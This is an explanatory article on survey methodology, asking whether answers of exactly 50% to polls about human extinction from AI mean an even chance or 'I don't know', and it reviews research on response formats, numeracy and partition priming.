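# Fifty-fifty answers in surveys about human extinction from AI

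## Why might "50%" not mean an even chance?

Pollsters sometimes ask people how likely it is, in percent, that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction by 2100. They then average the answers, and people cite the averages in arguments about how worried the public is. This works only if respondents who answer 50% mean an even chance. Research on percentage questions about health, life expectancy and money suggests that some people who answer 50% mean something else.

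Two people, Ruth and Colin, might both answer "50%" to the question about extinction by 2100, but for different reasons. Ruth has followed the subject for years, has weighed the arguments, and thinks extinction is as likely as not. Colin has no idea what the chances are but would rather not leave the box empty.

Both gave a *fifty-fifty answer*, meaning an answer of exactly 50% to a probability question, whatever the person had in mind. Ruth gave an *even-chance 50*, meaning that she thinks the event is as likely as not. Colin gave a *don't-know 50*, meaning that he has no idea what the chances are. The two answers look the same in a spreadsheet, so anyone who reads it will count two people who think AI has a one-in-two chance of wiping out humanity, when only one of them thinks so.

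### "Fifty-fifty" as a figure of speech

Colin's answer makes more sense as an everyday expression than as a calculated probability. The Oxford Advanced American Dictionary gives the literal meaning of *fifty-fifty*, so a woman with a fifty-fifty chance of winning is as likely to win as to lose. But people also use the phrase when they don't know. *50-50?* (2019), a China Daily column for learners of English, starts with equal odds and a few lines later gives a looser meaning, "it's hard to say". Someone who replies "fifty-fifty" when asked whether the plumber will come before noon has probably not calculated anything. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, suggested that some people do the same in surveys, writing 50 as a stand-in for the phrase.

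A probability is different from uncertainty about which probability to give. If you know a coin is fair, you can say with full confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, even though you don't know how the next toss will land. If somebody has bent the coin and you can't see how, you may well say 50% again, but you are guessing at the chance itself. You would also treat new evidence differently. After nine heads in ten tosses, you would probably put the run down to luck if you knew the coin was fair, but change your number a lot if it was bent.

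Philosophers call uncertainty *epistemic* when it comes from a lack of knowledge and *aleatory* when it comes from randomness (*It's all in your head*, 2026). In work on surveys, "epistemic uncertainty" usually means not knowing what probability to give, as in Colin's case. *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) uses the term this way when it contrasts the phrase "fifty-fifty" with a true numeric probability of 50%. Much of Ruth's uncertainty also comes from things she doesn't know, but she has a number that sums it up.

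Colin wasn't reporting a probability when he filled in the box, even if he knew nothing about the question. Under the principle of indifference, an old rule in probability theory, people should split their belief evenly between possibilities when they have no reason to favour any of them. That would make 50% the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and *It's all in your head* does argue that probability can describe any uncertainty, whether it comes from ignorance or from chance. But Colin may know just as little about whether a pandemic will cause human extinction by 2100, or an asteroid. By the same reasoning he would give each of those 50% too, for a total of 150%, although humanity can only go extinct once. So these 50s can't all be probabilities that he holds at the same time. Maybe Colin ought to have a probability, and with some help he could perhaps arrive at one.

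Some survey designers spell out what the number should mean. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI systems could have experiences, included instructions defining a 50% likely event as "equally likely as unlikely" to occur. This might well stop some people from using 50 loosely. It does not by itself help Colin, who can understand the instruction and still have no number in mind when he has to enter one.

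### Where the answers pile up

An *open-ended percentage question* asks for any number from 0 to 100 and shows no scale or list of options. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) treat this as the traditional survey format and contrast it with a visual scale, a line from 0% to 100% on which respondents click. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey on human extinction in general, participants typed the likelihood of extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years into a text box in the middle of a sentence, with no set range, and after each answer they said how confident they were in it. A box like that suits Colin's habit of saying "fifty-fifty", because he has to supply a number and the phrase already contains one.

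Researchers can see a bump in the graph of everybody's answers, though they can't see what Colin was thinking. There is an *excess at 50* when more people answer exactly 50% than the nearby answers would suggest. *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) calls this the "50 blip". In an invented example, 5% of respondents answer 40%, 4% answer 60%, and 16% answer 50%. A smooth curve through the neighbouring answers would put between 4% and 5% of respondents at 50%, so the excess is 11 to 12 percentage points.

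This comparison has to use 40 and 60 as the neighbours of 50, since hardly anybody answers 49 or 51. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, found that answers to percentage questions in the Health and Retirement Study, a large and long-running survey of older Americans, cluster at multiples of 10 and 5. Other answers are rare and mostly close to 0 or 100. Respondents may round to keep things simple or to show that they have only a rough idea of the chance, but economists who study this say they don't fully understand the reasons.

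Rounding also makes the excess at 50 harder to interpret. Even 40 and 60 are imperfect comparisons, because 50 is the rounder number and a person who leans towards 46 or 55 may well settle on it. That person believes the chance is close to even and is much more like Ruth than Colin, so part of the excess can come from people who do have a probability in mind. And because the excess is measured across the whole set of answers, it can suggest that the sample includes people like Colin but can't show which respondents they are.

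People also overuse 0% and 100%, and Bruine de Bruin and Carman describe peaks at both alongside the one at 50%. A 0 can mean "impossible" or "too unlikely to bother with". In their own survey, almost nobody who was given an empty box to fill in typed a decimal, so a person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand will most likely answer 0, or perhaps 1. A 100 can mean certainty or only strong belief. Hudomiet and Willis (2013), in *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data*, go further and model people's survival forecasts by treating answers of 0, 50 and 100 as signs that people are very uncertain about their own probability. For unlikely events, 10 is probably also a handy way to write "small, but not nothing", because it is the first multiple of ten above zero.

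### What a single 50 does to the results

A survey report usually summarizes the answers in one or two figures. The *mean* is the ordinary average, the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. The *median* is the middle answer when they are listed in order, or the point halfway between the two middle answers if the number of answers is even. A third figure, the *share answering at least 50%*, would be the basis for a headline like "one in ten think AI is at least as likely as not to wipe us out".

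Take ten invented answers to the extinction question:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50

The ten answers add up to 104, so the mean is 10.4%. The fifth and sixth answers are both 5, so the median is 5%. One answer in ten is 50 or higher, so the share is 10%. Suppose the 50 came from Colin, and an analyst who somehow knows this treats his answer as missing, a step called *reclassification*. The remaining nine answers add up to 54.

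| | With the 50 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.4% | 6% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Share answering at least 50% | 10% | 0% |

The share changes most, falling ten percentage points to zero. The mean falls by 4.4 points, more than two fifths of its value, and the median doesn't change. But if the 50 came from Ruth, the figures in the left-hand column are correct.

In a list of *n* answers, each answer of 50 or more adds 1/*n* to the share at or above 50, whatever the other answers are. A 50 shifts the mean by its distance from the average of the other answers, divided by *n*. In this list that is (50 − 6)/10, or 4.4 points. If the other nine answers had averaged 45, the same 50 would have shifted the mean by only half a point, so the effect depends a lot on most answers being low. For the median, a 50 counts only as one more answer on the high side. It can still move the median if there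 is a gap between the middle answers, and a large enough group of don't-know 50s will raise it.

The share has another weakness, because its threshold is exactly 50%, the answer whose meaning is in doubt. If a pollster instead reports the share answering *more than* 50%, Ruth and Colin both drop out and the figure for this list is 0% either way. Changing two words in a headline can therefore affect the figure more than the respondents' beliefs do.

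*What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015), an economics paper about how people forecast stock returns, warns against both taking every 50 at face value and deleting them all. Taking them all at face value biases any aggregate figure, but deleting them all is also wrong if some of them convey information. An analyst who deletes every 50 to remove Colin's answer also loses Ruth's.

### Why extinction from AI is a likely place for the problem

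People have no past cases of human extinction from AI to help them estimate its probability. Someone estimating their chance of dying in the next ten years can at least consider their age, their health and how long their parents lived. Most people also can't do much about whether AI causes extinction, and Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found more answers of 50 for events that left people feeling less in control.

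Many respondents have probably not thought much about extinction from AI. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports on a series of surveys in which the group asked US adults to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next hundred years. In December 2022, 7% named AI or something similar, and in the latest survey 24% did, which leaves about three quarters who didn't. The group calls the method rough, and a respondent may know the case against AI well and still list nuclear war, pandemics and climate change instead. When the group tried asking for probabilities of extinction, it had the impression, though not a count, that many people "would just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they saw no such risk from AI.

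By now, though, the public has some familiarity with the idea that AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, found that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. This weakens the argument that people answer 50 because they have never heard of the problem. It doesn't rule out that some people answer 50 to mean "I don't know", since people can worry about something without putting a percentage on it.

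In June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked US adults for the percentage likelihood of extinction from AI by 2100. It estimated that the most common answer was around 1% and that the mean was well above the median, so the answers had the same lopsided shape as the invented list. On a question like this, each don't-know 50 raises the mean more than it would if most people answered somewhere in the middle. But if extinction sounds absurd to Colin, he may express his ignorance with a 0 or a 1 instead, which would leave fewer don't-know 50s to distort the mean.

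All of this makes it plausible that some people who answer 50% about extinction from AI mean "don't know", but doesn't establish it. The researchers who found such answers were studying questions on other subjects, such as breast cancer, smoking, life expectancy and the stock market, and their results differ too much to supply a figure for AI. Gouret concluded that at least 65% of the 50s in his stock-market data conveyed no information. Kleinjans and van Soest, in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, concluded that rounding could explain almost all the 50s for three of the four questions they examined from the Health and Retirement Study. An analyst who applied Gouret's figure to a survey on AI would drop about two thirds of the fifty-fifty answers, while one who followed Kleinjans and van Soest might drop hardly any. Researchers would have to measure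 how many 50s mean "don't know" in surveys about extinction from AI.

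## How was it shown that some people say 50% to mean "I don't know"?

By the late 1990s, several surveys had asked people to estimate the percentage chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin looked at the spread of the answers for their 1999 paper and found a bump at 50 that seemed out of place.

A bump at 50 is easier to notice when the event is unlikely. If a survey asks whether a tossed coin will land heads, nearly everyone should answer 50, so people who have no idea can't be told apart from the rest. But if most people put the chance of an event below 20%, a cluster at 50 stands out. Some of the people in that cluster may just overestimate the risk. If overestimation explained the whole cluster, though, their answers should vary, with plenty at 30, 40 and 60 as well.

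### Thinking aloud

Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin ran two studies to find out where the extra 50s came from. Their research included interviews in which people thought aloud while answering open-ended percentage questions. According to Bruine de Bruin and Carman's later summary of the interviews, people commonly said "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty and didn't mean it as a number.

This is about as close as researchers have come to hearing a respondent think while answering. The evidence is imperfect because people who have to talk while they think may use everyday phrases more often than people who fill in a form in silence. The interviewer also has to judge whether a particular "fifty-fifty" was an estimate or a way of saying "I don't know".

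The other evidence doesn't depend on interpreting what people said. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin found that the bump vanished when respondents got a scale with explicit options instead of an empty box. If everyone who wrote 50 in the box had been like Ruth, they would have chosen 50 on the scale from 0% to 100% too, and the bump would have remained. Because it vanished, many of them can't have been strongly committed to that number. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that the empty box leads some people to write 50 when they have no idea.

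That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the disappearance of the bump shows. Changing the format shows that the number of 50s depends on the format, but not what any one person meant. A woman who thinks the chance is "somewhere in the middle" might write 50 in a box but click on 40 on a scale, with a rough probability in mind both times. She is less sure of her number than Ruth, but not as lost as Colin. To learn what individuals mean, researchers have to ask them about their answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) did this in *Measuring risk perceptions* by asking people whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances.

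A scale can also push people towards certain answers. The magnifier scale enlarges the part between 0% and 1% so that people can express very small chances. It produced fewer 50s than an empty box in the 1999 research, but other researchers have criticized it for biasing answers towards low probabilities. If they are right, it could make 50s disappear even among people who meant them. This objection applies much less to a plain line from 0% to 100%, which gives every part of the range equal space.

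### How a phrase turns into a number

In their 2002 paper, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues attribute the excess to an "intrusion" of the phrase "fifty-fifty". Suppose a survey asks Colin for the percent chance that he will get heart disease in the next ten years and gives him an empty box for his answer. No number comes to mind, but the phrase "fifty-fifty" does, because he says it whenever someone asks him about something he can't predict, so he types 50.

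Colin has to pick a place on a line from 0% to 100%, where he can see many numbers other than 50. He may notice that the chance of heart disease within ten years belongs nearer the 0% end for someone his age, or he may click somewhere without thinking. The proposed mechanism explains why he stops answering 50, but his new answer may still be a poor one.

If this account is right, answers of 50% should be more common among people who find percentages difficult, and on questions that are hard to put a number on. They should be less common when people can see the numbers they have to choose from.

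### Who answers 50, and to which questions

In 2000, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues compared two ways of asking a large sample of adolescents and adults about risks. A *singular* question is about one person. An invented example is "What is the percent chance that you will have a car accident this year?" A *distributional* question is about a population, such as "What percentage of drivers will have a car accident this year?" People answered 50 less often to distributional questions.

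This fits the proposed mechanism quite well. "What percentage of drivers?" is about a quantity, which a person can estimate by picturing a hundred drivers and guessing how many will crash. "Will you have an accident?" is about something that will either happen or not, and people answer that kind of question with "fifty-fifty" in conversation. But the two questions are also about different people. A reckless driver could sincerely believe that his own chance of an accident is 50% and that only 5% of drivers will have one. So part of the difference between the wordings could come from people believing different things about themselves than about others.

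The finding matters for questions about human extinction because they are hard to ask in the distributional form. A pollster can ask what percentage of smokers will die of lung cancer because there are many smokers, but there is only one humanity, and it will either survive to 2100 or not. The pollster could ask people to imagine a hundred possible futures and say in how many of them humanity dies out, but this is a strange exercise and may not help Colin much. The pollster could also ask for odds of "1 in X", and Colin would then have to turn "fifty-fifty" into "1 in 2" before he could use it.

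The 2000 study also found that answers of 50 were more common among children, less educated adults and people with lower *numeracy*, the ability to work with numbers and probabilities. The mechanism predicts this, because people who struggle with percentages should have more trouble finding a number. But coarse rounding predicts it too. Someone who isn't comfortable with percentages may divide the whole range into "no", "maybe" and "yes", and write 50 for every "maybe". This person does have an opinion about the chance, though a very rough one.

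### Three formats in a Dutch survey

In their 2018 study, Bruine de Bruin and Carman tested the formats on a much larger scale. They analysed the answers of 5,366 members of a Dutch online panel, which draws its households at random from the national population register. Two of the survey's eighteen probability questions were about the next day's weather, and the rest were about dying within the next 10 or 20 years, catching the flu with and without a flu shot, and getting heart disease.

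The researchers randomly assigned around 1,800 people to each of three formats. One group typed a number into an empty box. Another clicked on a linear scale from 0% to 100%. The last group clicked on the same scale, and then a box magnified the half percentage point on either side of the click so that they could adjust their answer. This magnifier works anywhere on the scale, unlike the older design, which enlarged only the lowest percentages.

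Respondents were assigned a format at random, so the three groups should have held about the same beliefs. A large difference in how often they answered 50 therefore has to come from the format.

| Format | Answers recorded as exactly 50% | Answers of 50% after rounding to a whole number | Average rating of the survey (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty box | 13% | 13% | 3.38 |
| Linear scale | 3% | 9% | 3.42 |
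| Linear scale with magnifier | 1% | 8% | 3.35 |

Much of the fall from 13% to 3% comes from the way the computer recorded the clicks. Both scales stored answers to two decimal places, so a person who aimed for the middle of the line and hit 50.31 didn't count as a 50, although she would have typed 50 in a box. After Bruine de Bruin and Carman rounded the answers to whole numbers, the linear scale still produced 4 percentage points fewer 50s than the box, a drop of about three in ten.

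The 50s that stayed may come from people like Ruth, who would choose 50 in any format, or from people who don't know and click on the middle of the line because it seems neutral. So the 50s can't be divided into 4 points that meant "I don't know" and 9% that meant an even chance.

The scales also reduced the answers of 0% and 100%. After rounding, the share of people answering 0% fell from 13% with the box to 5% with the linear scale, and the share answering 100% fell from 5% to 2%. The phrase "fifty-fifty" can't explain this, since nobody says it to mean 0% or 100%. Clicking on a line seems to make people give fewer round numbers in general. One reason is that the very end of the line is hard to click, and an answer that lands on 0.6 rounds up to 1. Some of the reasons probably apply to the 50s as well. The experiment therefore shows clearly that format matters, but it is weaker evidence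 that the scale works by keeping the phrase "fifty-fifty" out of people's answers.

Numeracy made a difference, as it had in 2000. With the empty box, people who scored below the median on an eleven-question numeracy test answered 50 on 15% of the questions, compared with 10% for everyone else. With the linear scale, the rounded figures were 10% and 7%. The share of 50s fell more among the less numerate group, as one would expect if they had been more likely to answer 50 when they couldn't come up with a number.

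People who answered 50 on some questions also tended to do so on others. A standard measure of this consistency, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.84 for the rounded answers. If someone answers 50 about tomorrow's clouds, the flu and their own death, they more likely have a habit of answering 50 than believe that all these events have even odds. But some of the consistency arose because several questions came in pairs about the same illness, with and without a preventive measure, and similar questions should get similar answers.

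### Were the answers on the scale better?

If people stop answering 50 and click somewhere else, their new answers could be closer to what they believe, or they could be noise. Nobody knows each person's true chance of dying, so Bruine de Bruin and Carman tested the answers' *validity*, which here means whether they correlate with the things they should. For example, older people should give themselves a higher chance of dying within ten years than younger people do. People who think they will probably catch the flu without a shot should be more likely to get the shot.

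The researchers measured these links with correlations, where 0 means that two things are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation between a person's age and their stated chance of dying in the next ten years was 0.43 with the box and 0.49 with the linear scale. Four months later the researchers asked people whether they had since had a flu shot, and 4,422 responded. The correlation between getting the shot and a person's earlier estimate of their chance of catching the flu without it was 0.27 in the box group and 0.38 in the linear-scale group.

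These were among the better results for the scale. Answers about dying within twenty years had a correlation with age of 0.62 with the box and 0.61 with the linear scale. The two formats were also about equal for heart disease and for taking aspirin to prevent it. Most of the differences between formats were too small to rule out chance, but every clear difference between the box and one of the scales favoured the scale.

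So the scale as a whole didn't make the data worse, and it may have made them slightly better. This doesn't mean that Colin's new answer is better than his old 50, because each correlation covers everyone in the group, and most of them wouldn't have answered 50 anyway. Each person saw only one format, so we can't pick out the people in the linear-scale group who would have typed 50 in a box and check their answers separately. Any improvement could come entirely from people who had a probability in mind and could place it more precisely on a line than in a box.

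The replacement answers may not be informative. Bruine de Bruin and Carman summarize a comparison from the 2002 paper, which suggested that people who write 50 in an empty box to mean "I don't know" will probably choose any number between 0 and 100 when they see a linear scale. If Colin clicks at random, the analyst learns no more from his answer than from his 50. An analyst can at least see a bump at 50 and know where the suspicious answers are, but probably won't notice a few extra answers scattered between 0 and 100.

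Even if scattering the answers removes the bump at 50, the mean could be just as distorted as before. Suppose that ten people in a survey have no idea and all type 50. If they are given a scale instead, they spread out evenly and answer 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. Their average is still 50, so the mean for the whole survey doesn't change. But only five of them now answer 50 or higher, so the group contributes half as much to the share answering at least 50%. This example is invented, and real people may not spread out so evenly.

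In the Dutch data, the average answers for unlikely events were higher with the linear scale than with the box. The box group's average was below 25% on ten of the eighteen questions, and the linear-scale group's average was higher on all ten, though only negligibly for dying within ten years. For getting heart disease in the next five years, the average was 14.5% with the box and 17.6% with the linear scale. Bruine de Bruin and Carman didn't see a systematic effect of format on the averages across all their questions, and for some of the likelier events the linear scale gave lower averages. One possible reason for the rise at the low end is that the scale reduced the number of 0s by more than the number of 50s, and anyone who aims for 0 but misses the end of the line gives an answer that is too high.

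The Dutch evidence suggests that a better format could easily raise the public's average estimate of the probability of unlikely disasters rather than lower it. Fewer people would answer 50, but fewer would also answer 0.

Respondents rated how difficult, clear, interesting, thought-provoking and enjoyable the survey was, and the linear scale got the highest average. On a five-point rating scale, it was only 0.04 points ahead of the empty box, which could be chance, and 0.07 ahead of the magnifier, which probably wasn't. Bruine de Bruin and Carman recommend that surveys switch from the empty box to the linear scale. This is sensible advice for most purposes, since people liked the linear scale at least as much and the answers were about as valid. But an analyst who wants to know how many respondents have no idea would lose some of the evidence by using it.

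### Beans and sliders

On the scales in the Dutch survey, respondents clicked on a line. Other surveys use a *slider*, a handle that the respondent drags along the line. In places where many people can't read, interviewers often use objects instead of numbers. *Touching beliefs* (Maffioli and Mohanan, 2018) compared a touchscreen slider with beans in six villages in rural Uttar Pradesh, India. It randomly assigned 300 adults, half of whom had no more than a primary education, to one of the two methods.

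People in the bean group received 20 beans and set aside more the more likely they thought an event was. Each bean was worth 5 percentage points, so 10 beans meant 50%. People in the slider group dragged a handle that started at 0%. Two pictures on the screen grew and shrank as the handle moved, and were the same size at 50%. Maffioli and Mohanan counted every answer within 2.5 points of 50 as a 50, because someone who wants 50 can easily let go of the handle at 49.

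Maffioli and Mohanan reported comparisons between the slider and bean groups for two questions. When people estimated their chance of having diabetes, the slider group gave fewer 50s, and a difference that large would turn up only about 2% of the time if the two methods were equivalent. When people estimated their chance of being alive in 20 years, there was no clear difference in the 50s. There was also no clear difference in the 0s or the 100s on either question, so only one of the six comparisons had a positive result. If the methods were equivalent and the comparisons were independent, at least one result this strong would still appear about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence that sliders prevent 50s.

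The averages barely differed. The slider group gave fewer 50s than the bean group, but here too that didn't mean a lower average. The mean for diabetes was 6.2% with the slider and 6.0% with beans. People found the slider easier, rating its difficulty at 2.3 out of 10, compared with 3.4 for the beans.

Neither group was given an empty box, so the experiment can't show how either method affects people's use of the phrase "fifty-fifty". Beans already make the range visible, and a person who puts ten on each side has at least seen what an even split looks like. The study is more useful as a warning that one kind of visual aid may do no better than another.

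Answers of 50% can still be common when a survey uses a slider. Waller, Rubin and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunity Passports' for SARS-CoV-2*, asked 1,204 adults in the UK to imagine that a test had found coronavirus antibodies in their blood, and then to mark on a sliding scale from 0% to 100% how likely they were to catch the virus in the future. The most common answer was 50%, which 10% of people gave. The median was 35%, so 50% wasn't popular merely because the typical person thought the risk was about even.

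Some of these 50s may well have been sincere. In 2020, a 50% chance of catching the coronavirus at some point was not an absurd forecast, even for somebody with antibodies. Waller and colleagues also had no group that answered in an empty box, so it is unknown whether people would have given far more 50s without the slider.

But some respondents may have used 50% to mean "average". Respondents had also said in words whether the test result meant no risk, a lower risk, an average risk or a higher risk of infection. Among those who chose "average risk", the median answer on the slider was exactly 50%. If most people's chance of infection is 20%, then 20% is the average risk and 50% is far above it. Some respondents seem to have read the slider as running from "low" to "high" and put "average" in the middle. Such a person has an opinion and knows how to express it, and means neither "as likely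 as not" nor "I have no idea".

A slider may encourage this reading, because the middle of a line is an obvious place to put anything moderate. In a survey about AI, someone who thinks AI is a moderately serious threat might drag the handle to the middle to show moderate concern, and would then appear in the results as someone who thinks human extinction is 50% likely.

Some people still gave strange answers with the slider, even though it showed them the range of numbers. Among those who had said that the test result meant *no* risk, answers ranged from 0% to 100%. People who had chosen higher risk categories generally gave higher answers, so most people probably understood the scale, but not everyone used it carefully.

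### Turning "likely" into a number

In all of these surveys, people were estimating how likely something was. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found many 50s when people instead had to work out what somebody else's words meant.

Their 1,202 participants, from the United States and Canada, read an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of the civilians would survive, or that half would die. Others read the same word with a range of percentages next to it, and a third group read only the range. The ranges came from NATO's guide for intelligence analysts, in which "likely" means 60% to 90% and "unlikely" means 10% to 40%. All participants saw a table of NATO's terms at the start, but half of the words-only group saw it without the percentages. Everyone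 then gave their best estimate of the probability the analyst had in mind, using a slider that started at 0.

An answer of 50% doesn't fit either word, since it lies above the range for "unlikely" and below the range for "likely". Even so, 23.3% of the people who had seen only the word answered exactly 50, compared with 5.5% of those who had seen the word and the range, and 2.6% of those who had seen only the range. In the words-only group, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or close to 50. When Mandel and Irwin left out everybody who had answered between 49 and 51, the medians moved into the ranges that NATO intended.

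This result supports the first step of the proposed mechanism, in which a person looks for a number and can't find one. People were randomly assigned to the three groups, which all used the same slider. Those who were given numbers used them, and many of the people who saw no numbers answered 50. The result also shows that 50s can be common on a slider, even when respondents have to drag the handle halfway across the screen to choose 50.

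The wording of the report may have contributed to the 50% answers. Every version mentioned "half" of the civilians, and in the words-only version this was the only proportion in the forecast. Someone reading quickly might have taken "half" as the analyst's estimate and answered 50%. The word alone can't account for all the 50s, because the other two groups also read it and few of them answered 50, but it might have had more influence on people who were given no other number.

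Mandel and Irwin noticed that their slider was so sensitive that someone aiming for 50 could easily land a point above or below it. When they also counted answers of 49 and 51, the share of 50s in the words-only group rose from 23.3% to 37.2%. This casts some doubt on the Dutch figures, where rounding to a whole number catches only clicks within half a point of 50. If many Dutch respondents missed by a full point, the linear scale removed even fewer intended 50s than the drop from 13% to 9% suggests.

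The people who answered 50 also didn't fit the pattern from earlier research. They were no less numerate than the rest, and they were older, averaging 47 compared with 43. The age difference doesn't directly contradict the 2000 study, which found more 50s among children, because Mandel and Irwin recruited only adults. But the earlier numeracy finding did fail to replicate, although the task was different. Perhaps some people who are good with numbers still don't associate words like "likely" with a number.

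Participants had used two more sliders to give the lowest and highest probability the analyst could have had in mind. Those who answered 50 gave narrower ranges than everyone else, 27 points wide on average compared with 33, although people who have no idea should presumably give a wide range, such as 10% to 90%. In the words-only group, a quarter of those who answered 50 gave the same number for the lowest and highest probability, compared with 3.7% of the other participants. Mandel and Irwin suspect that many of these people couldn't connect the word with any number at all, so a question about the lowest and highest numbers made no more sense to them than the first one had. If so, their narrow ranges don't show that they were more certain than the other participants.

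## Is ignorance confined to answers of exactly 50%?

People who don't know may also answer 10%, 20% or 80%, and an analyst who looks only at answers of 50% will miss them. Some people who answer 50% out of ignorance have reasoned their way to it and mean it as a number, rather than as the phrase "fifty-fifty".

### Two outcomes and no evidence

Nadia, a third respondent, knows as little about AI as Colin does, but she takes the request for a number seriously. She reasons that AI either will cause human extinction by 2100 or won't. She has no reason to favour either outcome, so she gives each a probability of 50%.

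Nadia is applying the principle of indifference, which gives each of *K* possible outcomes a probability of 1/*K*. Like Ruth, she would answer 50 whether the survey gave her a scale or an empty box. But her answer contains no information about AI, and she would give the same one about any event she had never heard of.

Some researchers even tell people to answer 50% when they don't know. Cucchetti, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons*, gave 278 doctors a test with 50 general-knowledge statements, such as "the Euphrates river runs through Baghdad". The doctors rated how likely each statement was to be true by clicking a button between 0% and 100%, and the instructions told them to click 50% if they were completely unaware or uncertain. This rule is sensible for a quiz in which about half the statements are true, and the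 scoring penalized confident mistakes more than cautious answers. But someone who followed the same rule in a survey about extinction would answer 50% to mean "I don't know" and think that was the correct way to respond.

Nadia's reasoning has a well-known weakness, which is that her answer depends on how she divides up the future. Imagine that the survey lists five futures for the year 2100 instead of asking a yes-or-no question:

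- AI has wiped out humanity.
- Something else has wiped out humanity.
- A small number of people survive.
- Life goes on much as it does now.
- People live far better than they do now.

Nadia knows nothing that favours any of these, so she gives each of them 20%. Her probability of extinction from AI has fallen from 50% to 20%, though she has learned nothing about AI. A pollster could lower it further by splitting the last future into three. A die's six faces are an obvious set of equal cases because the die is symmetrical. There is no such obvious way to divide up the future, and Nadia can't use the principle to decide which list to use.

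### How the wording changes the division

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, tested whether people answer like this. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week. This wording brings two possibilities to mind, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, so an equal share is 1/2. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which brings seven days to mind and makes an equal share 1/7.

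Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans and compiled the original results. In the first original study, 94 people answered three questions of this type. Ding and Feldman report that 19% of answers to the yes-or-no wording were exactly 1/2, compared with 8% for the other wording. Answers that matched an equal share of the longer list made up 19% with the yes-or-no wording and 49% with the other.

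The effects in the repeat were mostly smaller. In the table, "which-one wording" means the version that brings all the possibilities to mind, and "near 50%" means 45% to 55%.

| Event | Equal share of the full set | Median, yes-or-no wording | Median, which-one wording | Near 50%, yes-or-no wording | Near 50%, which-one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 14% | 24% | 15% | 19% | 11% |
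| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 14% | 20% | 15% | 11% | 9% |
| IBM rises most out of 30 stocks | 3% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 71% | 60% | 71% | 20% | 9% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 people | 10% | 70% | 50% | 5% | 8% |

The medians all moved in the direction that Fox and Rottenstreich would predict, although the difference for IBM was small enough to be chance. For the weekday question, dividing the probability equally across the full set gives an answer above 50%, so they would predict a rise. The median did rise, whereas it should have fallen if the which-one wording just made people give lower numbers.

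The evidence about the 50s themselves is weaker. The yes-or-no wording clearly produced more answers near 50% only on the two weather questions. Even on the Sunday question, 34% of the people who saw the yes-or-no wording answered within five points of one in seven, compared with 19% who answered near 50%. Everyone knows that a week has seven days, so the longer list was easy to think of with either wording. Extinction has no such familiar list, so a person who wants to divide the chances equally has little to work with except "yes" and "no". Reasoning like Nadia's could well be more common on questions about extinction than in these experiments.

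Fox and Rottenstreich also tested whether the wording changes what people do. They offered a choice between $10 for certain and a bet that paid $50 if one particular stock rose more than the other 29 in the Dow Jones index. With the yes-or-no wording, 23% of people took the bet, compared with 11% with the which-one wording, a difference that was barely statistically significant. When Ding and Feldman repeated the study, the figures were 21% and 24%, so the effect disappeared. The two tests weren't quite equal, because the original study paid some participants according to their choices and the repeat paid everyone a fixed fee. Even so, the wording may change the number people write down without changing what they would bet on.

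Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for each listed event. A pollster who listed five futures instead of two would therefore probably just replace a pull towards 50% with a pull towards 20%. Asking people for a range doesn't remove the problem either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the same dependence on the list when people give a lowest and a highest probability.

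Nadia's answer is also awkward to classify. Like Colin, she has no idea what the chances are, but if asked whether extinction is as likely as not, she would sincerely say yes. That makes hers an even-chance 50, so an analyst who removes only the don't-know 50s would keep it. Keeping it is reasonable if the survey is meant to record the probabilities people hold. If the survey is meant to show how dangerous the public has judged AI to be, her 50 adds nothing, because she hasn't made a judgement about AI.

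### A pull towards the middle

Colin, Ruth and Nadia all answer exactly 50%. Someone who is less lost than Colin might have a number in mind but not trust it much, and move it towards the middle to be safe. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, model this as a weighted average. For a percentage question with 50 as the middle, it is:

stated answer = *w* × belief + (1 − *w*) × 50

Here *w* is the weight that the person puts on their own belief, from 0 to 1. Suppose a man thinks the chance of extinction from AI is 2% and has a *w* of 0.8. His answer is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.6%, which he would probably round to 10 or 12. If he had believed 90%, the formula would give 82%, so the pull toward 50% raises low answers and lowers high ones. At a *w* of 0, the answer is 50% whatever the person believes, which makes Colin the extreme case of a much more common habit.

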